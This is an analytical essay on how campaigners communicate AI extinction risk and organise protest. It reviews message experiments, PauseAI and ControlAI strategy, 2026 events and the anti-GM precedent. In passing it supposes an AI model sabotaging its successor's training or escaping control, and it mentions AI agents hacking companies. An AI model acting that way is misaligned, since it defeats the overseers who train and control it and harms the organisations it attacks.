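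Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told ScienceBlog in a comment on the Annenberg survey that the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do" and that either party could gain by convincing people it had the right approach to AI. Even among those who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. If Levendusky is right, politicians can raise the salience of AI by disagreeing about it in public. The risk for campaigners is that voters would then adopt their party's view of AI, and Republicans who now think it is moving too fast might change their minds.

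## Which messages change minds or prompt action

Since 2023, researchers have tested messages about AI risk on well over 15,000 people. Their studies measure belief in the risk, support for a policy, and willingness to act. A message can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, measured all three in an experiment described in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article focused on the danger, one on promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised belief in the risk the most: 9% of its readers gave the risk the highest score of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. It also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

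The results were different for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the US already regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for it. The hopeful one raised it slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance. The hopeful article's readers were more convinced that regulation would work. The hopeful and frightening articles also made people a little more likely to say they would read or talk about the risk. Johanna warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and with only one article per tone, some other feature of the writing could explain the differences. The pattern still makes sense, because the truck driver in Minnesota who said he could do nothing to control AI was already worried, and a scarier article would probably not have helped him.

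Belief may also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI chatbots' attempts to persuade 14,779 people affected real acts such as signing petitions and giving to charity. The chatbots raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the study found no evidence that their effects on attitudes were correlated with their effects on behaviour. Chatbots can answer objections, unlike leaflets, so ordinary campaigning may not have as large an effect. The study still gives reason to doubt that a change of opinion is a sign of future protest.

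### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that campaigners should lead with everyday harms. Its lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants to mobilise the public on AI. In October 2025 the researchers asked 1,063 Americans to compare messages and pick those that would most motivate them to act, such as by signing a petition or writing to a politician. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

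In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages, picked at random, and chose the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, prevents people from rating everything highly. A message chosen as most and least compelling equally often scores about zero. Each message appeared roughly 3,500 times, so the ranking doesn't depend on a handful of answers.

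Messaging about jobs scored highest on average. The three messages about children also did very well and were about equally effective. Messaging about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk scored lowest. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and its best result was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

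The researchers suggest three reasons. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. Research on other subjects supports all three, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not test them on AI.

A forced ranking can't show that any message would get people to act. It only orders the six themes, which could all be useless or all be powerful. The survey also had no control group, and people were predicting their own behaviour, since nobody was given a petition to sign. Seismic's focus groups give a reason to doubt those predictions. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme may therefore lead more people to retrain than to call Congress.

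Three short messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could write about extinction. In the mental health theme, one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, pulled the average below zero. Without it, the average was zero. One badly chosen message can therefore shift a theme's result considerably, although the researchers concluded that theme matters more than wording.

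The average also doesn't show whether a message moves many people a little or a few people a lot, which matters to organisers. Suppose a message about jobs would lead one person in ten to sign a petition, while a message about extinction would lead one in a thousand to volunteer every weekend and have almost no effect on anyone else. The jobs message would rank much higher, but a new protest group might prefer the volunteers. The researchers note that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community to act. They treat those people as unusual, which is surely right, but small movements often start with such people.

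The paper also describes two groups as especially easy to mobilise. They come from a separate survey, in June 2025, of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The researchers used a clustering method to sort respondents into 20 groups by attitude, and looked for groups that combined worry about AI with a habit of civic action.

- "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, are educated, use AI heavily and protest more often than average. They are twice as likely as other people to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job.
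- "World Guardians", about 31 million, are somewhat older, better off and socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI. They worry about future generations and about AI in warfare, but feel that their own jobs are fairly safe.

These are sensible people to approach, since they already take part in politics. But the message test used different respondents and did not sort them into these groups, so it can't show that a warning about jobs is the right way to reach World Guardians. Their other answers suggest it may not be.

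Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest, designed a test closer to real action. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who are concerned and the few who take part in campaigns. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Messages about environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

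Messages about extinction came last in both the American and British tests, which used different methods, so their weakness is unlikely to be a fluke. It is less clear which messages work best. Jobs came first in America but scored only moderately in Britain. The American test had no environmental theme, so it could not show how Americans would respond to concerns about water and electricity use.

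### What extinction arguments do to readers

A message that is less effective than others can still change the minds of people who see it. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to inform the public about existential risks, tested this in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*. She ran ten surveys of 50 people each, using a different news article or video in each survey. Before and after reading or watching it, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do so.

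On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate 4.8 points more than articles did.

The 40% is probably too high. Georgiadis counted anyone who moved AI up the list as more aware and anyone who moved it down as unaffected, so random changes of mind could only raise the total. People who have just watched a video about AI and extinction can also guess what the researcher hopes to hear, and there was no control group to measure that effect. The results for individual items ranged from 26% to 64%, but with 50 people in each survey, chance can move a result by about 14 points in either direction. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and a reader of the summary warned that its American users are unusually liberal and educated.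 Georgiadis did not test how long the change lasted. She cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, which would leave a rise of three or four points.

A more recent experiment found that alarming articles can change people's general view of AI without clearly changing whether they believe humans could lose control of it, which is the belief campaigners care about. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms. Afterwards the readers took a much more negative view of AI's effect on society. They also had less faith in safety testing, though the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after, which may account for some of the change. The result on loss of control was inconclusive.

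The same researchers gave another 718 people neutral articles, some of which described AI as something that thinks and makes decisions, as a human does. This wording made little or no difference to readers' views, so campaigners can probably worry less about it than about what they claim.

### Distraction from present harms

Some critics of extinction warnings, especially researchers who study bias and misinformation, say the warnings distract from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Each participant saw five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, except a control group, which saw none.

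Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which rose slightly in the first experiment. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But that result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

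Across all the groups in that last experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, which supports Seismic's view of which concerns the public starts with. But the experiment also removes one reason for avoiding the topic of extinction, since raising it doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes more generally that people who worry about one danger from AI tend not to stop worrying about the others.

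Hoes and Gilardi's experiments largely rebut the claim that stories about extinction make individual readers care less about AI's present harms. They did not test the critics' other concern, that these stories take up news coverage and lawmakers' time that would otherwise go to problems such as bias. A person can rate every danger as serious, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time.

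### The dispute over where to begin

Advocates of starting with nearer harms argue that lawmakers will not defy a rich industry until voters care, and that voters care about their jobs and children. They also argue that the resulting laws can do more than their first supporters intended. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives the example of suicides linked to chatbots, which could lead to mandatory safety tests, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection. These measures would also help against catastrophic risks.

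There is a partial precedent in Britain, where one family's tragedy helped to produce a broad law with a regulator to enforce it. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017, her father campaigned about the harmful posts that Instagram had shown her, and a coroner later found that online content had contributed to her death. The Online Safety Act of 2023 went well beyond posts about self-harm, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots.

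But that law governs what companies show their users, not which systems they may build. A test of what a companion chatbot tells a depressed teenager would not show whether an unreleased research model would sabotage the training of its successor. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* concedes that a campaign could get no further than age limits or parental controls. Many parents would then reasonably feel that they had won and leave the campaign, and the people who feared superintelligence would have a smaller coalition and no law that addressed their fear. People with other aims could also take over a broad movement, as Leicht warns in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*.

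Another objection is that an organiser who mainly fears extinction but talks only about children is hiding the reason for the campaign. Parents who find out later may feel used, and industry lobbyists would willingly tell them. skluug made a similar complaint about advocates who denied any likeness to *Terminator*. The objection doesn't apply to someone who sincerely cares about both problems, or to a leaflet that opens with jobs and explains the fear of extinction on its second page. None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether worry about jobs grows into worry about superintelligence.

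The message tests only partly settle this dispute. They show that opening with nearer harms works better for a campaign that wants large numbers of people to demand some regulation of AI. They don't show which opening works better for a campaign to stop companies from building superintelligence, because a person who would sign a petition to protect children from chatbots may not sign one to halt the most advanced research. A better experiment would give everyone the same petition for a ban on superintelligence and vary only the opening paragraph.

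Campaigners may be able to warn of catastrophe through a concrete story. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a comparison of several stories about harm from AI. The most compelling was set in an imagined future and featured an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI, while the others came from real news reports. This suggests that extinction messages may fail partly because they don't feature particular people. However, the nerve agent story is about people misusing AI, which is easier to picture than an AI that escapes control.

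### People who have never heard the argument

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the lobbying plan of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, thinks much of this effort to find the right frame is misplaced. He distinguishes between getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. He thinks AI policy groups act as if persuasion were the hard part, so they worry about seeming respectable and avoid talking about extinction. In his view, most people, including most politicians, have never heard that superintelligence could kill everyone or what it would take to prevent that. He argues that somebody should tell them plainly before concluding that they can't be convinced, and he cites ControlAI's meetings with lawmakers as evidence that this works.

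Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* offers some support. The group has repeatedly asked about 300 Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. The share who named AI, robots or something similar rose as follows:

| Survey | Named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
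| December 2025 | 24% |
| Autumn 2026 | 34% |

The latest rise, of 10 points, is slightly larger than chance would normally produce with samples of this size. More Americans now connect AI with extinction without being prompted, even though general worry has barely grown in Pew's polling since 2023.

Two-thirds still don't, but some of them may have heard the argument. Someone who knows it well but thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are all more likely would count as unaware. The question measures a mixture of knowledge and belief, and Alfour's claim depends on separating the two.

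People who are new to the argument seem easier to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, and then answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin. They surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 33% raised their estimate of the risk, 7% lowered it and the rest did not change it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it.

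This is what Alfour would predict, but the newcomers were not typical. They had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and the audience's median estimate of the risk was already about 50% before it began. Some newcomers may also have raised their answers out of politeness to the speaker, who was running the survey.

The harder problem for Alfour is that informing people may not lead them to act. By the end of Georgiadis's surveys, participants put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a century at one in five, on average. Most people who give such an answer presumably carry on as before. They may well need information first, but they also need something to do and a reason to think it will help.

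One argument for informing people doesn't depend on what they do next. A reader of Georgiadis's results disliked measuring success by how many people had "a new nightmare". A defender of the study replied that people have a right to know, and that nobody he knew wished they had been kept ignorant of climate change in the 1990s.

### Paying online creators

If most people have not heard the argument, the obvious remedy is to reach many of them cheaply, so campaigners have started paying video makers who already have an audience. ControlAI, for example, sponsored a video about the dangers of AI on SciShow, a YouTube science channel with millions of subscribers. A familiar presenter can bring the subject to people who would not read a policy report or attend a talk. Georgiadis's finding that videos moved people more than articles also supports this approach, although she paid her participants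 to watch.

Campaigns like to report views, because platforms count them automatically and the totals are large. But views don't measure whether a video changed anyone's mind. YouTube counts a view of one of its short videos as soon as it starts, so someone who swipes past after a second adds one to the total, and the same person can add several. Platforms also recommend videos to people who have watched similar ones, so much of the audience may already have been worried about AI.

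Suppose a video gets a million views from 600,000 different people, and 200,000 of them watch long enough to hear the argument. If half of those already agreed with it, the video has reached 100,000 people who might change their minds. A view count alone doesn't show whether the video reached 100,000 such people or 5,000, or how many of them live in a country whose lawmakers the campaign wants to influence.

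In a 2025 comparison of AI safety channels, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen counted minutes watched instead of raw views, and adjusted them for the quality of the audience and the message. Minutes are a better measure because a view may last only a second, too short to absorb an argument. But the adjustments rested on Abramovitch and Chen's own judgement, and someone can watch for twenty minutes without being persuaded.

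To test whether a video changes minds, a campaign could advertise it in some randomly chosen towns, then poll those towns and others a month later with questions that don't mention the video. To learn whether viewers act, it could give each creator a separate link for writing to a lawmaker and count the letters sent through each link.

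## How campaign groups turn concern into organised pressure

Someone convinced by a video about superintelligence still has no meeting to attend and may not know which politician to write to. Campaign groups try to provide meetings and tell people whom to contact. The best documented group is PauseAI, whose leaders, Da Rui and Fournes, published a long account of its work and the theory behind it in mid-2026, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They were appealing for money, so they had reason to present the group's record at its best, but they also listed ways it could fail.

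### PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023 on the chat service Discord, and a handful of people came to its first protest that May. Three years later it had groups in more than 15 countries and had spent less than $600,000 in total. It wants a binding treaty that halts the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI until people know how to control it. Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer who spent two years building the French branch unpaid, now runs the organisation.

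PauseAI's size depends on who is counted. In 2025 it claimed just over 600 members. An undated PauseAI roadmap lists more than 2,000 people on its chat server but only about 100 volunteers. By mid-2026 around 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, and the French branch, the first to support itself, had more than 100 paying members.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership and, in mid-2026, three employees. One employee said its top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts. Its director, Holly Elmore, publicly condemns people who work for AI companies, and some people in AI safety complain that her attacks are personal and unfair. Da Rui and Fournes stress that the two groups are distinct. A reader answered that no disclaimer would help while the groups share a name, because outsiders will credit or blame both for whatever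 either does.

Stop AI, based in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Transformer expected the movement to split over whether to commit peaceful but illegal acts.

### The official who agrees and does nothing

Da Rui and Fournes illustrate their theory with an imaginary member of the European Parliament who meets an expert from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence.

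1. The briefing is excellent, and she more or less believes it.
2. She considers the cost of acting. She would have to fight an industry that her own government is courting, and get ahead of colleagues who would rather wait.
3. She looks for a benefit and finds none, because no voter has ever written to her about AI. She does nothing.
4. Over the next six months, many of her constituents write to her, and they seem likely to remember the subject at an election.
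5. She hears the same briefing again. Now she can defend acting on it to her colleagues, and she might gain votes.

The argument was as good at the first briefing as at the second. Only the price of agreeing with it changed.

Fournes draws a second mechanism from an earlier career in finance. A fund manager who loses money when the whole market is down keeps the clients, but one who loses money alone looks incompetent. Politicians face the same asymmetry, so they avoid expressing unusual opinions, even ones they privately hold. Visible supporters therefore offer politicians votes and the protection of not being alone if the opinion turns out to be wrong. Economists have studied such herding among investment managers since at least 1990, but the application to AI policy is Fournes's own.

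PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, a shorter page on the group's website, instead says the core problem is that politicians lack information and haven't taken in the danger emotionally. If so, volunteers should explain the risk to as many politicians as they can, whereas on da Rui and Fournes's account a politician who fully understands the risk can still need a hundred letters before acting. Each diagnosis is probably right about some politicians, but a group with so little money has to choose which ones to spend it on.

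The real case behind the story is weak evidence. In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament, where Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green member, agreed with the organisers. In one passage da Rui and Fournes write that a member, evidently Bricmont, could not act without public support. In another, they write that she asked for more of it. The second remark is much milder, and a politician can make it to almost any campaigner without risk. Neither version shows what she would do if she had that support.

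The same conference may offer a small counterexample. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the Parliament, suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI towards limits on development beyond certain levels of ability. Da Rui and Fournes credit the conference with this suggestion. If they are right, a conversation persuaded Benifei before any constituency existed, although suggesting limits takes much less commitment than fighting for them.

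The third step has better support from an Australian volunteer, who reported that a politician's aide had never heard a constituent mention AI. Given the polls, the volunteer found this hard to believe and concluded that being concerned is very different from contacting someone. In Tasmania, however, a single letter from a volunteer led an MP to offer a meeting. When nobody else is writing, the first few letters may be enough to get a politician's time, even if it takes thousands to win a vote.

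Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that governments restricted human cloning without a constituency demanding it. But they argue that far stronger commercial and military interests are pushing AI forward, and that stopping them will take a counterweight. This is plausible, but the strength of those interests also makes the task harder.

### Five conditions for a pause

Da Rui and Fournes think a pause requires all of the following:

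1. A public mandate so visible that leaders gain by signing a treaty.
2. Enough agreement among experts and other influential people that pausing is the responsible course.
3. Enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive.
4. A technical and legal framework that is ready to use.
5. The capacity to turn a sudden event into political action.

PauseAI works on the first, third and fifth, and leaves the other two mostly to scientists and policy organisations. It is in a weak position on the third because it has no organised presence in Asia and PauseAI US runs the American campaign independently. The international federation is therefore largely absent from the two countries that lead in AI. PauseAI hopes that a middle-sized power will convene the talks, as Britain did with its AI summit in 2023. British voters could push their government to invite the United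 States and China, but they can't make either country accept.

The website describes a second route that needs fewer governments. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that companies use to train AI, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that TSMC uses. PauseAI reasons that if any one of the three stopped, so would the industry. That would make a few thousand organised Dutch voters unusually valuable. But this route would require a company to give up much of its business, or one government to bear the cost and its allies' anger alone.

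These five conditions are the judgement of experienced campaigners. No research shows that they are the right ones, or that meeting them would be enough. The fifth is based on an idea from the writers and organisers Mark and Paul Engler, which is also a judgement from experience. They describe a "moment of the whirlwind", when an event suddenly brings in far more people than a movement normally has, and a prepared group can win what seemed impossible a month earlier.

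PauseAI also borrows from the activist Bill Moyer, who held that a lasting movement needs people in four roles. Citizens make the concern respectable, reformers work inside institutions, change agents organise the public, and rebels force the subject onto the agenda through defiance. Da Rui and Fournes cast PauseAI as a change agent and ControlAI as a reformer, and they call the scheme a "practitioner's heuristic, not a law". Such rules tend to come from movements that people remember, and a group that recruited patiently for ten years without ever seeing a surge of public action is much less likely to appear in a book about organising.

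### Worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment

On what makes politicians notice a movement, PauseAI relies on an academic. The sociologist Charles Tilly, who studied two and a half centuries of protest, observed that movements try to display four qualities:

- **Worthiness**, through sober behaviour and the presence of clergy, professors or parents with children.
- **Unity**, through shared banners, slogans and demands.
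- **Numbers**, through turnout, signatures and letters.
- **Commitment**, through marching in the rain, giving up food or risking arrest.

Tilly once suggested multiplying the four qualities together. On that view, a small group can make up for its size with dedication, but a group that scores zero on any one quality has no strength. Nobody can put a number on worthiness, so the multiplication is a way of thinking about strength, not a way to calculate it. Tilly was also describing what movements display, which doesn't tell us how strongly each display affects a politician's decisions.

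PauseAI does best on worthiness. Its German branch got 152 professors to sign a statement calling for firm limits on AI. In August 2025, about 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety promises. DeepMind had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, it let the institute test its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The company may have planned this anyway, but the letter was plausibly a small success.

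Keeping supporters united is harder, although PauseAI's name contains its demand, which discourages members from drifting towards another one. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. PauseAI's best-known protest, held in London in February 2026 jointly with a new British group called Pull the Plug, drew about 300 people, roughly half from each group. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists complaints about copyright theft, surveillance, misinformation and environmental damage, and doesn't mention extinction. A politician watching the march would have seen two causes, although Da Rui and Fournes report that people who had come because of present harms ended the day supporting a pause.

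Making it easier to email politicians can increase the number of messages but weaken each one as a sign of commitment. Da Rui and Fournes argue that clumsy letters still work because politicians notice that constituents took the time to find out whom to write to and what to say. PauseAI's new online tool, Activoice, removes most of that effort by letting a supporter send a personalised email in under a minute. The tool produced thousands of emails across 14 countries in its first campaign, but a staff member who receives 300 such emails in one afternoon will probably guess that they were generated through an online campaign.

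The most committed protesters have often acted outside PauseAI. Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week in 2025, told Transformer that a short PauseAI protest had been frustrating and too easy for a company to ignore. But Benjamin Schmidt, who helps lead PauseAI Germany, gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) profiles him under a headline about why worry about AI drives so few people onto the streets.

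### Recruiting through people who know each other

Recruitment is the part of PauseAI's plan with the strongest research behind it. In 1964, civil rights groups recruited students to spend the summer registering Black voters in Mississippi, where they faced beatings and murder. The sociologist Doug McAdam later compared the applicants who went with those who withdrew. Nearly all the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other volunteers and to have organised before. Strength of conviction made much less difference to whether they went.

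An earlier study, by David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson, found that people mostly join movements through someone they already know. The sociologist Damon Centola has since shown that demanding or controversial behaviour usually spreads only when several trusted contacts adopt it, whereas news can spread through just one. An accountant who sees a frightening video about AI may mention it at lunch, but she is unlikely to protest outside Parliament until two or three of her friends are going.

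This explains why so few of the many people who are worried turn up. It also suggests that buying more YouTube views will not by itself recruit many activists. PauseAI therefore trains organisers who train other organisers, as Ella Baker did in the civil rights movement. About 80 people from 15 countries attended its training event in Brussels in February 2026, and some of them founded a Belgian branch within weeks.

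McAdam studied people who risked their lives. A Saturday march in London involves much less risk, so friendships may matter less in recruiting for it. Recruiting through friends also tends to bring in similar people. PauseAI Germany finds many local leaders through existing AI safety groups, whose members mostly know one another. Elmore has said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", which is a problem for a protest movement that recruits first from among them.

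Campaign groups can try to win over organisations that already have members. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists PauseAI and ControlAI as supporters alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several Christian groups. A teachers' union has branches, mailing lists and members who have known each other for years. An endorsement from its head office doesn't bring those members to a protest, but it gives organisers a reason to ask them. Fournes is at least 80% confident that ten times the money would let PauseAI build a large and effective movement in under two years. That figure is a personal judgement, and none of these studies supports such a precise estimate.

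### ControlAI's list of names

ControlAI starts with politicians. Its staff ask lawmakers for meetings, explain that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and invite them to support a public statement. One of its advisers reported briefing more than 70 British lawmakers between late 2024 and May 2025. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign. If all of them sat at Westminster, they would make up about 7% of its members.

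The front page of ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The British statement that the lawmakers endorsed is milder, warning that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security and asking the government to introduce the binding rules it promised for the most powerful AI. Lawmakers who sign publicly commit to that position, but not to voting for a particular bill or supporting an outright ban. The Labour Party made the promise in its 2024 manifesto, so Labour MPs who signed were asking their own government to keep it.

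Even so, PauseAI's theory does not easily explain the 100 signatures. Unlike the imaginary lawmaker who heard a good briefing and did nothing, these lawmakers acted without a mass movement behind them, perhaps because signing carries little political risk. In September 2026, Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in both Britain and the United States to ban the technology. These bills are a harder test, because a lawmaker who fights for one against party leaders is spending the political capital that da Rui and Fournes have in mind.

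By publishing the names, ControlAI also makes it safer for other lawmakers to speak out. The first MP to warn about extinction looks eccentric, but that matters much less once 100 colleagues have done the same. PauseAI hopes to give lawmakers similar protection through support from their constituents. Support from colleagues is much easier to arrange, but it may also be easier to undo, because a party leader can put pressure on 100 lawmakers more easily than on the public.

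### The surge of September 2026

Events in autumn 2026 provided a rough test of PauseAI's theory. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said publicly that AI researchers earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. The news followed reports of AI agents hacking companies. Fournes told supporters to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and policymakers.

Tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). PauseAI UK demonstrated outside Downing Street on 15 September. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) linked the protest to an Anthropic researcher's estimate that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10%. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, recalled that only two people had attended the group's first protest in 2023.

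| London protest | Turnout |
|---|---|
| PauseAI UK's first, 2023 | 2 |
| Its largest by early 2025 | Under 50 |
| Joint march with Pull the Plug, February 2026 | About 300 (Pull the Plug estimated 500) |
| PauseAI's march to Downing Street, 21 November 2026 | "Hundreds" or about 1,000 |

Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported hundreds of people at the November march. The figure of around 1,000 comes from a small online publication's article about a different protest, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Turnout had more than tripled in nine months if 1,000 is right, and not quite doubled if it was 500. Even 1,000 marchers would be at most one for every twenty people who had signed up in September, assuming that "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

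Other groups used the same moment to organise protests. Irreplaceable worked with Women's March, National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and others on its *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, which called on Americans to walk out on 20 October. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. On 5 December, Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people through London behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, protesting against data centres as well as AI. Established movements can gather a crowd quickly because they already have members, and they bring their own demands.

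It is unclear how much the protesters influenced the government. On the day of the September demonstration, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said that ministers should "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing AI. That description fits Coxon and other insiders better than the crowd in Downing Street. Officials may simply have been reacting to the same news as the public.

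PauseAI had told donors that its money would run out in October 2026. It needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. The British branch was still active enough to march in November, but a branch can run on its own donations and volunteers, so the march is weak evidence about the international organisation's finances. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) wrote on 25 November that grassroots groups had been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety, and that money would be useful within weeks. Gates founded one such group and is not a neutral source. By contrast, Leading the Future, a network of political committees that backs pro-AI candidates, launched in 2025 with over $100 million, more than 160 times what PauseAI had spent in its first three years.

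### Protests against genetically modified food

Small protests have sometimes beaten rich industries. In 2023 a researcher who had taken part in AI protests studied one case, the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops, using the historical literature and a survey of six historians.

Activists had questioned GM crops since the 1980s, but most Europeans had barely heard of them and politicians took little interest. Then, between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Several governments imposed national bans from 1997. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and its competitors followed. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which halted approvals across the EU for several years.

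Small groups got attention by dressing as superheroes inside the offices of Monsanto, a seed company, or by protesting naked at a world food summit. Others destroyed crops in test fields, which made trials more expensive. The number of trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The researcher found no marches of tens of thousands of people behind any of this.

The researcher gave much of the credit to trigger events, which are shocking, highly publicised incidents that make people see a problem. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, and the first GM crops reached Europe at about the same time. In February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. These events made people distrust officials and fear unnatural science, although neither the disease nor the cloning had anything to do with the safety of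 GM maize. Activists who had been making their case for a decade were ready with an example. This supports PauseAI's plan to build an organisation before a crisis, but it also suggests that the crisis may be only loosely related to the danger campaigners care about.

We can't tell from this case how much the protests achieved, because opinion, press coverage and protest all intensified together. The activists also had powerful allies, including Green parties in several national governments. The researcher thought AI protesters lacked such allies in 2023, and so judged a short-run pause unlikely despite several reasons for optimism. One was that the AI industry seemed to lobby no more heavily than biotechnology companies had. That is now hard to believe, given the scale of Leading the Future's money. But protesters now have some allies, as lawmakers in two countries have proposed banning superintelligence.

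AI is a harder target for campaigners than GM food was. GM food offered shoppers almost no benefit, so they could easily refuse it, while hundreds of millions of people use AI products and would miss them. Supermarkets could change suppliers to keep worried customers, but consumers can't boycott an AI model that a company hasn't released. Governments also see more military value in advanced AI than they saw in GM crops.

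The biggest difference between the GM campaign and PauseAI's is that the GM campaign could succeed in a single region. It showed that a few thousand activists can close a regional market. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on about 100,000 hectares, while American farmers grew them on more than 70 million, and Europeans who didn't want to eat GM food could call that a victory. But if the danger is a superintelligence that escapes control, a European ban wouldn't protect Europeans while the United States was free to continue. PauseAI therefore needs a treaty that covers every country able to build the technology.

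Most scientists who have studied approved GM foods consider them as safe as ordinary ones, so the campaign against them won without being right about its main fear. AI campaigners who cite this precedent show that protest can succeed, but their opponents can fairly reply that success is not evidence that protesters understand the risk.

### A thousand marchers and 650 constituencies

Nearly two-thirds of American adults, about 170 million people, think AI is developing too fast. But a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside a major technology conference in San Francisco on 17 September 2026, at the height of the alarm, drew about two dozen people (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

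Britain's numbers are better but still small. If 1,000 people marched in November and came evenly from the country's 650 constituencies, each MP had one or two of them as constituents. Even if the 300 people who marched in February all came from different constituencies, more than half of the constituencies had no marcher. By comparison, the National Rifle Association, which American politicians do fear, claims millions of members.

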